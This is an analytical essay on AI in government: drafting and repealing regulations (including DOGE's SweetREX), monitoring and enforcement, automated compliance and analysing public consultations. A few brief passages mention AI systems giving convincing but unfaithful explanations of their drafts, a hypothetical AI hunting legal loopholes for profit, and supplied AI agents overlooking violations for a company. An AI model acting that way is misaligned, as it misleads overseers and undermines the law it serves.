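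The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, according to an employee briefed on it, but had not published the rule when ProPublica reported this. The department's later AI policy, dated 26 August (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026), requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate any AI results used for a final action document. The policy permits AI as widely as is practicable and lawful, with more oversight for uses that are frequent or have a large impact. It doesn't specify how an employee should validate a draft or how long that should take, so either a line-by-line review or a quick read could comply. The transportation secretary signed the policy with a placeholder, "July XX, 2026", still in place of the effective date.

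### Repealing rules with AI

A US agency generally has to write a new regulation to overturn an old one, a process that typically takes a year, Government Executive reported in July 2025. Software that speeds up drafting therefore helps agencies remove protections as fast as they create them. It may help even more with repeals, because the binding text is just a deletion and nearly all of the writing is justification.

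DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, planned to use AI in this way to put half of all federal regulations, about 100,000 rules, on a "delete list", according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*. Its staff expected each agency to draw up its part of the list in less than four weeks. Agencies would then answer public comments and submit formal proposals, in time to "Relaunch America" on 20 January 2026.

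DOGE's best-documented tool is SweetREX, which it presented at HUD in the summer of 2025. According to WIRED's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX*, the tool runs mainly on Gemini and is named after its main developer, Christopher Sweet, who had until recently been a third-year student at the University of Chicago. SweetREX was meant to analyse every HUD regulation and recommend keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. According to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), its targets included rules that cost companies money or held back innovation, and rules that classified people by race.

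DOGE told HUD's staff that attorneys would review the AI tool's suggestions and that the offices responsible for each programme would stay in control at every step. But FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes instructions under which the proposed eliminations were "the default case". Staff who disagreed had to write their reasons in a spreadsheet. *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*, an account by the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward of records it obtained, includes a covering email that called the spreadsheets the system's "thorough analysis" of each office's regulations.

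That arrangement makes keeping a rule more work than deleting it. An official with 200 proposed deletions and a week to review them can accept one by doing nothing, but has to research and defend every objection. The tool would then decide most cases without anyone overruling the staff. If a rule instead stayed unless an official wrote down why it should go, the same software would leave far more of the decisions to people.

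DOGE claimed that SweetREX would cut rulemaking time by at least 90%. A DOGE presentation dated July 2025 put the saving in staff hours at 93%, though The Daily Beast noted that the basis for the figure was unclear. As part of its estimate for SweetREX, DOGE assumed that lawyers and policy staff need about 36 hours to review 100,000 comments on a proposed rule, or 1.3 seconds per comment, and that the tool would reduce this to 2.4 hours. Many mass comments are identical, which speeds up review, but a former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the review often took weeks even for rules the department was trying to issue quickly. If the real baseline is weeks, the tool might save more time than DOGE claimed, but the 36-hour assumption also suggests that whoever made the estimate did not know how officials do the work.

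It is unclear how many regulations have been repealed because of DOGE's tools. The presentation credited AI with decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations, which some news reports described as 1,083 regulations already repealed. A person familiar with the HUD documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, showed whether the department had written or rescinded any rule based on SweetREX's recommendations. HUD's public list of AI uses does not include the tool.

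DOGE has ended, but the White House has also shortened a later stage of rulemaking, in which the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant rules for the president. OIRA checks an agency's economic analysis and looks for conflicts with other agencies' work. It normally has up to 90 days and takes about 60 on average. According to The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025), a new memo cuts that time dramatically. If agencies produce more drafts with AI, OIRA's staff will have less time for each one, even though those drafts need closer checking.

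### AI in legislatures

The documents on SweetREX also describe a plan to use it to write new federal statutes. A few governments and parliaments have gone beyond planning, mostly with narrower tools.

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious programme. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which was to link the country's laws to court judgments and public services in one database, so that AI could track the effects of a law and suggest amendments. The Financial Times reported that the government expected this to make lawmaking 70% faster. The country is an unusual test case because its parliament, the Federal National Council, is largely advisory, so the government doesn't lose the time it saves on drafting to parliamentary disagreement.

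The US House of Representatives uses software for a more limited purpose. Its Comparative Print Suite, which the House opened to all staff in 2022, shows how a bill would change existing law. Bills often consist of instructions to strike some words and insert others, which almost nobody can follow without seeing the original statute. The software interprets these instructions and displays the amended text. This helps members understand a bill but leaves the wording to human drafters. Italy's Chamber of Deputies went further in 2025, when it presented a tool that helps deputies write amendments.

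Individual politicians can use AI to draft laws without waiting for an official tool. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously before Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The ordinance was short and apparently harmless, but the vote showed that a legislature could pass a law without realising that AI had drafted it.

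The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments, advised parliaments in its December 2024 guidelines on AI to begin with low-risk uses and keep people responsible for the results. The House's comparison tool fits that advice well. An amendment-writing tool is a harder case, because members could use it to file thousands of amendments that nobody has time to read.

### How accurate the drafts are

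The savings announced by the Transportation Department, DOGE and the Emirates are all promises. One of the better measurements comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025), in which law students did realistic legal tasks with or without AI. With AI, their productivity, measured by both quality and time, rose by 34% to 140% on most tasks. The largest gain amounts to 2.4 times as much work per hour, while DOGE's 93% saving would mean about 14 times as much. The students used models from 2024, so a repeat would probably find larger gains, but DOGE made its claim only a few months after the study appeared.

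Students who used a reasoning model on its own introduced some hallucinations, while those whose tool retrieved legal sources introduced about as many as students without AI. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested commercial legal research tools from 2024 that also used retrieval, and found that they still gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Some of those answers cited a real case for something it did not establish, so checking that the case exists would not catch the error.

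Current models make far fewer mistakes, but they are less consistent than a single test suggests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) compiled 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of each question, their average fell to 86%. Most of the errors involved interpreting images, so the gap may well be smaller for legal text. A drafting office should still want to know how consistent a model is, because the office will use it hundreds of times and on provisions that differ only slightly.

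Small error rates also add up over a long document. If a model gets each citation right with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 citations in a preamble are right is about 13% (0.98^100). With 99.9% accuracy per citation, it rises to about 90%. Agencies can catch many of these errors with automated checks, and human drafters make mistakes too, so a flawed first draft is not in itself a reason to reject the tool. But "good enough" is a risky standard for the text an agency publishes.

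Judges can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Ascher notes that this review is deferential in theory but often rigorous in practice. Even Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, which supports using AI to find rules worth cutting, says that a court might reject an error-laden rule over a minor, easily fixed mistake. Drafting a rule in 30 days saves no time if it fails in court two years later.

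### Rules of unknown authorship

People can challenge a rule over an error, whether an official or an AI model made it. A rule is harder to challenge when it has no obvious errors but officials approved it without exercising their own judgement. Ascher argues that an agency cannot meet its legal duties by just proofreading a model's draft, because the law requires the agency itself to weigh the relevant factors and respond to comments. Courts have not yet tested this argument, and a challenger would first have to know that a model wrote the rule.

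Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University and former OIRA official, examines this problem in a forthcoming article (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rulemakings, and readers can't reliably recognise AI-generated text. Courts also assume that officials have done their work properly unless someone shows otherwise (the "presumption of regularity"). A challenger therefore needs evidence that only the agency has.

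The public has never known which employees wrote a regulation, or whether an interest group supplied some of the wording. Agencies also hire contractors to read and summarise comments, according to *Notice & Comment*, and to write rules, according to Dooling. Dooling thinks this secrecy may have been acceptable while people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and in Dooling's view AI "undermines it completely". That may be too strong for an agency whose experts use a model to polish their own prose, but it fits the Transportation Department's plan much better, because the model would produce most of the reasoning and the staff would correct it.

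The obvious evidence of how officials used AI would be their prompts and the model's answers. HUD has withheld more than 100 documents about how DOGE's team used AI to pick out regulations to change or eliminate. It claimed that AI prompts fall under the exemption that protects an agency's internal deliberations, although the Freedom of the Press Foundation says this has no apparent legal precedent. The Transportation Department's new policy is to delete prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must first archive anything that counts as an official record, but they have to recognise it as one within the week, and a lawsuit over a rule typically begins months later.

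Even full records may not show why an AI system drafted a rule as it did. Lauren McFerran, who directs the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, doubts that a court could follow how an advanced system reached its conclusions, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. Judges cannot directly examine a staff lawyer's thinking either, and normally review the reasons an agency gives. But the agency can ask the lawyer why the draft rejected an alternative, whereas a model asked the same question may give a convincing reason that played no part in the drafting.

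### The argument over a ban

Public Citizen, the consumer group cited above on regulatory delay, believes the federal government should not use AI in rulemaking at all. Skerry (2026) gives the group's reasons in *Don't Believe the Hype*. Part of the case is that current models are weak, and Skerry compares them to the predictive text on a phone. That comparison fits how developers first train a model better than it fits what the best models can now do, and this part of the case will get weaker as models improve.

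Other parts do not depend on the quality of the models. Skerry argues that reviewers would have to verify everything a model relied on and also look for important evidence it had missed, which would probably take longer than having experts assemble the record themselves. The memo includes no measurements, and whether this takes longer surely depends on the task, such as whether a lawyer is checking one court case or every relevant precedent.

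Skerry also thinks that AI solves the wrong problem, because agencies have plenty of ideas for rules and are stopped mainly by corporate and political opposition. The soot standard supports this point, since its longest delay came from a change of government. Public Citizen also objects on moral grounds. Officials have to decide how much clean air is worth when nobody can put a price on it, and the group does not want a system without moral judgement to make such decisions.

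Defenders reply that AI need not make the decisions. Americans for Prosperity Foundation wants models to search the Code of Federal Regulations for duplicate rules and rules that depart from what Congress ordered, so that staff know where to look. In 2023 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, recommended something similar for finding outdated rules, typographical errors and wrong cross-references. Skerry cites other proponents who expect AI to compare the effects of a proposed rule across more variables than people could handle.

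This is a good answer for searches whose results staff can check one at a time. A total ban would give up those gains and leave regulators slower than the companies they regulate, which will use AI anyway. The answer is much less convincing for SweetREX, which also began as a search for rules that exceed their statutes but came with a default in favour of deletion. Both sides could accept the same software and still disagree about whether keeping a rule or deleting it should require justification.

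Public Citizen does not expect to get its ban, so Skerry's memo sets conditions for agencies that use AI anyway, including testing before deployment, continuous human monitoring and disclosure of when and how they used it. Skerry insists that officials must never rubber-stamp the software's recommendations in retrospective review, where agencies decide which existing rules to keep.

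## Monitoring companies and enforcing rules

Even a well-drafted regulation has little effect if companies can break it unnoticed. Regulators have never had enough staff to read everything companies send them, so they rely on samples, occasional inspections and tips. An AI model can read everything companies submit, but how much this improves enforcement depends on what companies report and how many investigators can follow up.

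### From report to penalty

A monitoring tool collects data from companies' filings, transaction records or public sources. A model compares each item with the rules and past cases, and flags any that look suspicious. Staff rank the flagged cases and investigate as many as they have time for. If they confirm a violation, the agency orders the company to correct it or imposes a penalty, which the company can usually contest.

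Vaintrob proposes such a tool for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. A model might flag a trading company that was founded two months ago, has ordered far more advanced chips than its stated business needs, and shares an address with a company the bureau has already fined. These facts wouldn't prove smuggling, so an investigator would still have to find out who owns the company and where the chips went, which could mean visiting a warehouse in another country.

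Financial supervisors have more data, because markets record every order and trade. A model could pick out a trader who keeps placing large orders and cancelling them seconds later. The trader may be trying to move the price or reacting normally to news. The difference is the trader's intent, which trading records show only indirectly.

Supervisors of AI developers have far less data, and most of it comes from the developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). So few companies are this large that officials could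 probably read every report themselves. AI would help more with tasks such as searching the technical logs behind a report or noticing when two developers describe the same flaw in different words.

No tool can flag an incident that a developer missed or decided not to count. Kolt notes in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) that both state laws refer to models doing things that would be crimes, such as extortion or theft, if a human did them. The developer is the first to judge whether its own model has done such a thing. In the EU, the AI Act defines a serious incident with AI systems in mind, and the definition fits the underlying models poorly, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The European Commission's guidelines extend the term to cover serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, but they are not binding.

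### Why investigators become the limit

In an invented example, an agency receives 100,000 filings a year, and 1% of them, or 1,000, break the rules. The tool it uses to find violations catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000 filings. It therefore flags 900 violations and 4,950 lawful filings, so only about 15% of the flagged filings break the rules, even though the tool classifies about 95% of all filings correctly. Lawful filings are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

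Suppose the agency's investigators can examine 1,500 filings a year. The tool may flag its 5,850 filings in an afternoon, but the investigators would need almost four years to examine them all. The table shows how many violations they would find in one year if they picked at random from the flagged filings, and what would change if the agency improved the tool.

| Tool | Filings flagged | Real violations among them | Violations found in 1,500 investigations |
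|---|---|---|---|
| None (random checks of all filings) | – | – | 15 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 5,850 | 900 (15%) | 231 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 5,940 | 990 (17%) | 250 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,890 | 900 (48%) | 714 |

Even the basic tool makes the investigators about 15 times as productive, which is a strong reason to use one. But about 670 of the violations it catches still go uninvestigated. Making the tool more sensitive barely helps, because the investigators are already fully occupied. Reducing its false alarms would triple the number of violations they find, whereas hiring twice as many investigators would double it.

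An agency would do better than these figures if it ranked the flagged filings and started at the top, though it would not reach the bottom 4,350 this year. It would have to choose whether to rank them by likelihood of a violation, harm or ease of proof, and each would give a different list. A large company with good lawyers can make a case last for years, so an agency that ranks for quick results will tend to investigate small companies.

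The agency would also have trouble confirming that its tool catches 90% of violations, since investigating flagged filings doesn't reveal how many the tool missed. The 94,150 unflagged filings contain 100 violations, so investigators would have to examine about 940 of them to find one. That would take more than half of their year, and a busy agency will be tempted to skip this check.

### Evidence from tax authorities

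Tax authorities have some of the best evidence on how such tools perform, and two experiments in Senegal reached opposite results. In one (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, World Bank working paper, 2025), tax inspectors chose half of the country's annual audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The tax authority was also 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits, so a flag does not always lead to an investigation, even when one is scheduled.

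The researchers attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. The algorithm was simple and transparent, but they estimate that machine learning would have detected only moderately more evasion.

The other experiment concerned property tax in Senegal's capital. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) varied how far the city relied on officials or on algorithms to value buildings, and compared the results with professional assessors' valuations. The algorithms were significantly more accurate than the officials. They also treated similar properties more alike and made the tax fairer between cheap and expensive ones. People who owed the tax did not mind whether an algorithm had set it.

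Much of the contrast probably arises because a building's value depends largely on features that a census can record, whereas tax evasion depends on what the taxpayer has kept out of the records. An experienced inspector may know that a shop is always full even though it reports hardly any sales. Monitoring large companies is more like choosing audits than valuing buildings, at least when the company wants to hide the violation. Richer data would help the algorithm, and language models can now read contracts and correspondence that a risk score leaves out, so the audit result may not hold for newer tools.

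The property experiment also showed that systems relying entirely on rules did better than hybrids that combined the algorithm with officials' judgement. Knebelmann and colleagues found that the officials did worse because they knew too little about property values, not because they were colluding with owners. Human review seems to improve accuracy only if the reviewer knows something the algorithm does not. There may still be other good reasons to keep a person in the process, such as having someone who can explain a decision or refuse to carry it out.

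The US tax agency, the IRS, uses machine learning to choose which returns to audit, including those of large partnerships and hedge funds, according to *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025). Its models also help rank cases by how much money they might bring in. The same survey reports that an improved, AI-driven process at the Treasury recovered more than $375 million from cheque fraud in 2023. That figure is the total recovered, and the Treasury might have recovered some of it with its older methods. The Senegalese studies are more informative because they compare the algorithm with officials doing the same job.

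### Companies that automate compliance

Companies are also automating their compliance work. In 2023, finance industry representatives told the White House that senior security staff spent from 30% to more than 50% of their time on regulatory compliance (Healey 2026, *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance*). Much of that time goes into describing the same security measures to different regulators in different formats.

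Automated compliance starts with writing the rules in a form that software can read. One format, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, lets a company's computers report whether their settings meet a requirement. Software then assembles the results into a separate report for each regulator. AI can do the parts that need prose or interpretation, such as matching a security measure to the rules it satisfies. Google found that AI cut the work of drafting incident reports by just over half. More than 50 public companies use AI software from the start-up Petual to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting, according to *Startup Petual raises $25 million for its AI tools* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

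Some of these methods could give regulators better evidence. Netflix takes parts of its own network offline at random so that its engineers have to build systems that recover. A regulator that wants to know whether a company can survive an outage usually gets a written plan. A company that tests itself this way could show that it had already recovered from ten outages that day. Healey, who advises one of the security vendors the article mentions, admits that few companies could do this yet.

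Industry has long asked governments to harmonise their overlapping cyber rules. In *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, published in the online magazine Lawfare in November 2026, Healey and Pearl (2026) still support harmonisation but argue that it matters less than ever, because AI can absorb most of the cost of duplicative or burdensome rules. They add that most of the benefit does not require the most advanced AI agents.

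This argument is convincing where regulators' requirements duplicate each other, but less so where they conflict. If five regulators want the same facts in five formats, software can produce all five reports for little more than the cost of one. But if one regulator requires a pipeline operator to install critical software fixes within 15 days, and another requires it to test every fix for 30 days first, the operator can't comply with both, whatever reporting tool it uses.

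Cheap compliance may also remove the pressure to simplify the law. Companies complain about badly designed rules because they have to pay people to follow them. If software follows them at almost no cost, the rules can accumulate until nobody can follow them without software. Kulveit and colleagues proposed the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people still understand the law. By that measure, automated compliance could reduce people's understanding even as it lowers every company's costs.

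In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) see falling compliance costs as a way to settle arguments about when to regulate AI. They generally disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but together they propose "automatability triggers", under which a law takes effect only once software can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a bill that would punish people for exporting the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain AI models without permission. The bill would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that make it substantially easier or cheaper for a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect a month after the commerce secretary found that a tool could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%. The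 tool would also have to produce a summary that a person could check.

A 1% error rate is demanding, but whether it is good enough depends on how rare violations are. In the earlier example of 100,000 filings, a tool that just met both limits would flag 1,980, and half of those would be lawful. Dangerous models might be much rarer than one in a hundred, in which case most flagged models would be harmless. O'Keefe and Frazier also acknowledge that a dangerous ability might appear before the tool that detects it, and the law would then be triggered too late.

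Software also can't reduce every burden of compliance. It can't guard a data centre or replace human testers where a rule requires people to probe a model. If a law makes developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights, software can't shorten the wait.

### Who checks the checker

Once a company uses software to write its compliance reports and a regulator uses software to read them, a violation can get through without anyone checking the facts. Recent accusations against Delve, a compliance start-up, suggest how this might happen, although they come from anonymous former customers and the company denies them.

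Delve helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on how well a company protects data. Corporate Compliance Insights reports an allegation that 493 of 494 such reports were nearly identical, with the same grammatical errors and only the customer's name and logo changed. The accusers also say Delve sent customers to auditors who approved whatever they received. Some of those customers handle Americans' health data, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Delve replied that it does not issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what its critics call fabricated evidence was standard templates (IANS Research, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026).

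Even Delve's defence shows how it can become unclear who is responsible. The customer relies on the software company, the software company points to the auditor, and the customer's own clients see only a certificate. If the accusations are true, comparing a few dozen reports would have exposed the problem. A regulator could do that in minutes with an AI model if it had collected the reports in one place.

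Many companies do not check their own tools either. *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026) describes a finding that compliance teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine. Skipping the checks may not cause the fines, since a careless team probably makes other mistakes too.

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that companies using an approved compliance tool could face fewer inspections, or that regulators could presume they had obeyed the law unless someone proved otherwise. A company that fed the tool false or incomplete data would lose this protection. But someone has to inspect the company to discover the false data, and the protection makes inspections rarer. A regulator could address this by fully inspecting some protected companies at random, and by testing the approved tools on made-up companies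 with known violations to see which ones they miss.

O'Keefe and Frazier also imagine a company's AI asking a regulator's AI whether a plan is legal and getting an answer almost at once. The system could keep the company's information from human regulators unless a dispute arose, which would make companies more willing to ask. But officials would then lose a useful source of information, since companies' questions show what an industry is planning.

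The company's tool and the regulator's tool may also make the same mistakes. Kolt points out that AI agents with different legal jobs are likely to run on a few models, so their errors will often coincide. If both tools misread an exemption the same way, their agreement will look like confirmation. An agency can reduce this risk by using a model from a different developer, or ordinary software where the rule is simple enough, though it would still rely on companies it supervises to provide its AI.

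### Near-perfect enforcement

Better tools might also make enforcement too strict. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, observes that agencies now detect only some violations because they have limited staff. With AI agents that work much faster than people, authorities could discover and punish even the most trivial breach, which lawyers call "perfect enforcement".

If a rule required restaurants to record their refrigerator temperatures every 30 minutes, a human inspector who saw a gap of 34 minutes would probably ignore it. An automated system would fine the restaurant each time, and no official would be there to notice that the rule was stricter than necessary. Kulveit and colleagues count leniency like the inspector's among the things that protect people from a state, and it disappears when no person applies the rule.

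Kolt worries more about unjust laws. Civil disobedience would become nearly impossible if the authorities caught every act immediately. People who wanted to challenge a law in court might face penalties before they could make their case. Whoever controlled the agents would also gain a great deal of power. A company that supplied them could have them overlook violations that suited its business, and an authoritarian government could use them against its critics.

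Penalties would need to change as well. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a fine's deterrent effect depends on its size multiplied by the chance of being caught. If breaking a rule gains a company $10,000 and the chance of detection is 5%, the fine has to exceed $200,000 to make the violation unprofitable. At a 90% chance of detection, a fine of about $11,000 would be enough. If a legislature gave regulators tools that improved detection this much but left the old fine in place, companies would face a fine about 18 times as large as deterrence required, even though the legislature had never voted to punish them more heavily.

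Supporters of AI supervision reply that regulators are far from this point and detect too little of what large companies do. Vaintrob warns that without better tools, AI companies might start taking increasingly consequential actions that regulators neither understand nor supervise. Kolt's own article includes an argument for the same side from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines an AI with all the world's financial data and laws and the goal of making as much money as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find loopholes that people cannot recognise. A regulator without comparable tools could not close them.

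Both sides may be right, because they mostly have different subjects of monitoring in mind. Kolt's examples include traffic cameras and the policing of online conversations, which affect individuals. A bank or an AI developer has lawyers and lobbyists to argue its case, so it does not depend on an inspector's leniency. A legislature could therefore allow close automated monitoring of large companies and forbid it for ordinary people. This distinction would be hard to maintain in finance, because a bank's records consist largely of its customers' transactions, and a government that can search them for violations by the bank can also search them for violations by its customers.

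Near-perfect detection also does not lead to near-perfect enforcement as long as people have to investigate each case. The danger grows when an agency with too few investigators acts without them. If the agency in the invented example fined every filer its tool flagged, it would punish 900 violators and 4,950 companies that had done nothing wrong, which would then have to prove their innocence. A milder policy would be to ask all 5,850 to correct or explain their filings, and to issue fines only after an investigator had examined the case. Many of the companies would presumably use AI to write their explanations, and someone at the agency would have to decide which ones to believe.

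## Public comments, consultations and deliberation

Governments ask the public for its views before making decisions, and they often receive more text than officials can read. AI tools can sort these submissions, help a group find a position that most of its members accept, or speak on someone's behalf. These tools could save a great deal of time, but their effect on gradual disempowerment also depends on whether people take a larger part in decisions or AI only says more on their behalf.

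### Sorting submissions

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Analysts normally read a sample of responses, list the recurring themes, and then read the rest, marking the themes each person raised.

The Department for Transport's Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), which uses Google's Gemini models, follows the same steps. Language models read all the responses several times and propose a list of themes, including rare ones that the department calls "golden insights". Officials check the list against a random sample of responses and correct it. The models then reread every response, and the tool assigns a theme to a response if most of them identify it. Officials receive the sorted responses, with estimates of how common each theme is, and write the report themselves.

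The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) estimates that the tool saves 50 to 70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation (about 15,000 responses). In its first four live uses, the tool processed 200,000 responses and saved roughly 15,000 hours. The estimate of hours saved assumes analysts would otherwise have read every response closely, but for very large consultations they sometimes read only a sample. In a smaller trial, planners in Greater Cambridge cut the time spent analysing responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to the UK housing ministry's post *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026).

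Accuracy is harder to measure, because two careful readers often disagree about how to interpret a response. The Department for Transport and the Incubator for AI, a government team that built a similar tool called Consult, both report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a tool misses themes or assigns wrong ones.

| Comparison | Did people see the tool's labels first? | F1 score |
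|---|---|---|
| CAT and human analysts | No | 0.75 |
| CAT and human reviewers | Yes | 0.93 |
| Consult and one reviewer | Yes | 0.82 |
| Two reviewers of Consult's labels | Yes | 0.71 |

CAT scored much better when reviewers started from its labels and changed only those they disagreed with. The two tests used different consultations, which may explain some of the difference in scores. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, may also have led reviewers to keep doubtful labels.

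In the last two rows, Consult matched a reviewer better than two reviewers matched each other, so its evaluators concluded that the tool is at least as good as a human process. But this comparison favours Consult because both reviewers started from its labels. If they corrected different labels, they would end up further from each other than either was from Consult. The blind test of CAT is better evidence. On the questions where the department could also compare human analysts with one another, CAT generally agreed with the analysts at least as well as they agreed among themselves.

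Most of Consult's labelling errors would not have changed the overall picture. When reviewers corrected its labels, the common themes moved by only half a place on average in the ranking for each question.

### Who still reads the responses

The Department for Transport requires officials to check the list of themes, because CAT on its own found only about 75% of the themes that human analysts found. Checking the labels on individual responses is optional. The UK government also announced that it would use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response, although they can search the responses on a dashboard.

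Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. When Consult was evaluated on a disability benefits consultation, the median check took 19 seconds. At that pace, the experts could have checked about 4,200 of the water review's responses, or one in twelve, in 22 hours. The review's team also read the responses from "stakeholders" in detail, so a water company could expect a person to read its response, but a customer's response may have been read only by the software.

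Reading a random sample of responses shows officials the common views but can easily miss rare ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing a point that one response in 100 makes, an official has to read about 300 responses, which takes about eight hours at the average pace CAT's reviewers reported. For a point that one response in 1,000 makes, this rises to about 3,000 responses and 80 hours. Such a point can still be decisive, for example if a single wheelchair user notices that a new platform design blocks the ramp. CAT's search for golden insights may find it, but officials cannot rely on the models' confidence to identify mistakes. The department found that the models' confidence in their labels was almost the same whether or not reviewers thought the labels were right.

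According to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the team is testing Consult on a few live consultations, has no room for new ones, and plans a wider release in 2027.

In July 2023, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) proposed changes to its foreign quarantine regulation and began work on a tool that uses generative AI to judge whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposal. HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, the health department's record of the tool, explains that a classifier trained on comments about one rule might not work for the next, and lists documentation of the evaluation data as missing. According to a Bloomberg Environment story quoted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), by August 2026 the CDC was using such a tool and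 the Transportation Department was using AI agents to categorise comments.

Another CDC project groups similar comments so that staff can review them faster. Staff still review every comment themselves, which the agency considers a legal requirement, according to HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling to Automate Review*.

Language models can tell whether a comment supports or opposes a proposal more consistently than they can identify its arguments. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon et al., 2026) tested four models on 1,260 comments about a US rule on which foods shops must stock if they accept food stamps. All four were 93 to 96% accurate, on average, at telling supporters from opponents, but they described the arguments very differently. Two found about 235 themes each on average, while the others found 162 and 137. The lists had almost no wording in common, partly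 because the models used different words for the same idea.

Disagreements between models about what a comment means matter because a US agency has to answer the significant arguments in the comments, however many people make them. Suppose a shopkeeper writes that fresh vegetables will spoil before anyone in the village buys them. One model might file this under costs to business and another under access to food, and the agency might answer only the point about costs. The deepest disagreements disappeared when the models were given a fixed list of 17 categories, but Najera and colleagues think the list only hid them. They suggest running several models and having staff read the comments on which the models differ. In a small test with 40 comments, a human reader who saw the models' labels often found an interpretation that was not among them.

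Software that processes every response can represent respondents more fully than analysts who read one in ten, but it does not give respondents more say in the decision. Officials who read fewer responses themselves are also less likely to come across one that changes their minds.

### When comments cost nothing to write

Counting comments was unreliable even before generative AI. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fabricated. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million fake comments supporting the repeal, and a college student used automated software to submit more than 7 million opposing it.

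Those fakes were mostly crude, but a language model can write each one differently and in the tone of an expert. Broughel compares the likely result to the market for used cars that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a "lemon" will pay only an average price for either. Owners of good cars then stop selling, which lowers the average further. A detailed comment used to take time and perhaps a lawyer's fee, so it was evidence that the sender had something at stake and probably something to say. If anyone can produce one with no effort or expense, agencies may discount all of them, and people with real knowledge will stop writing.

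Suppose an agency has time to study 100 comments closely and receives 100 that look expert, 80 of them from people who know the subject. AI then raises the number that look expert to 4,000, but still only 80 come from people who know the subject. If staff choose 100 at random, they will study about two of those 80. An engineer deciding whether to spend a week on a comment now knows that staff have a one in 40 chance of studying it closely.

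An agency need not choose at random, though, and it risks losing in court if it ignores a significant comment. A sorting tool could pick out comments for their substance, such as a measurement or cost missing from the agency's own analysis, rather than their polish. Staff would then have to confirm that the measurement is real, since AI can invent data. The old system was also unfair. Broughel acknowledges that the largest regulated companies have long dominated the process, and cites legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who found that they can overwhelm an agency with technical material. A small business that could never afford a lawyer can now use AI to write a competent comment. Whether AI-written comments do more good than harm probably depends on how easily agencies can check the facts in them.

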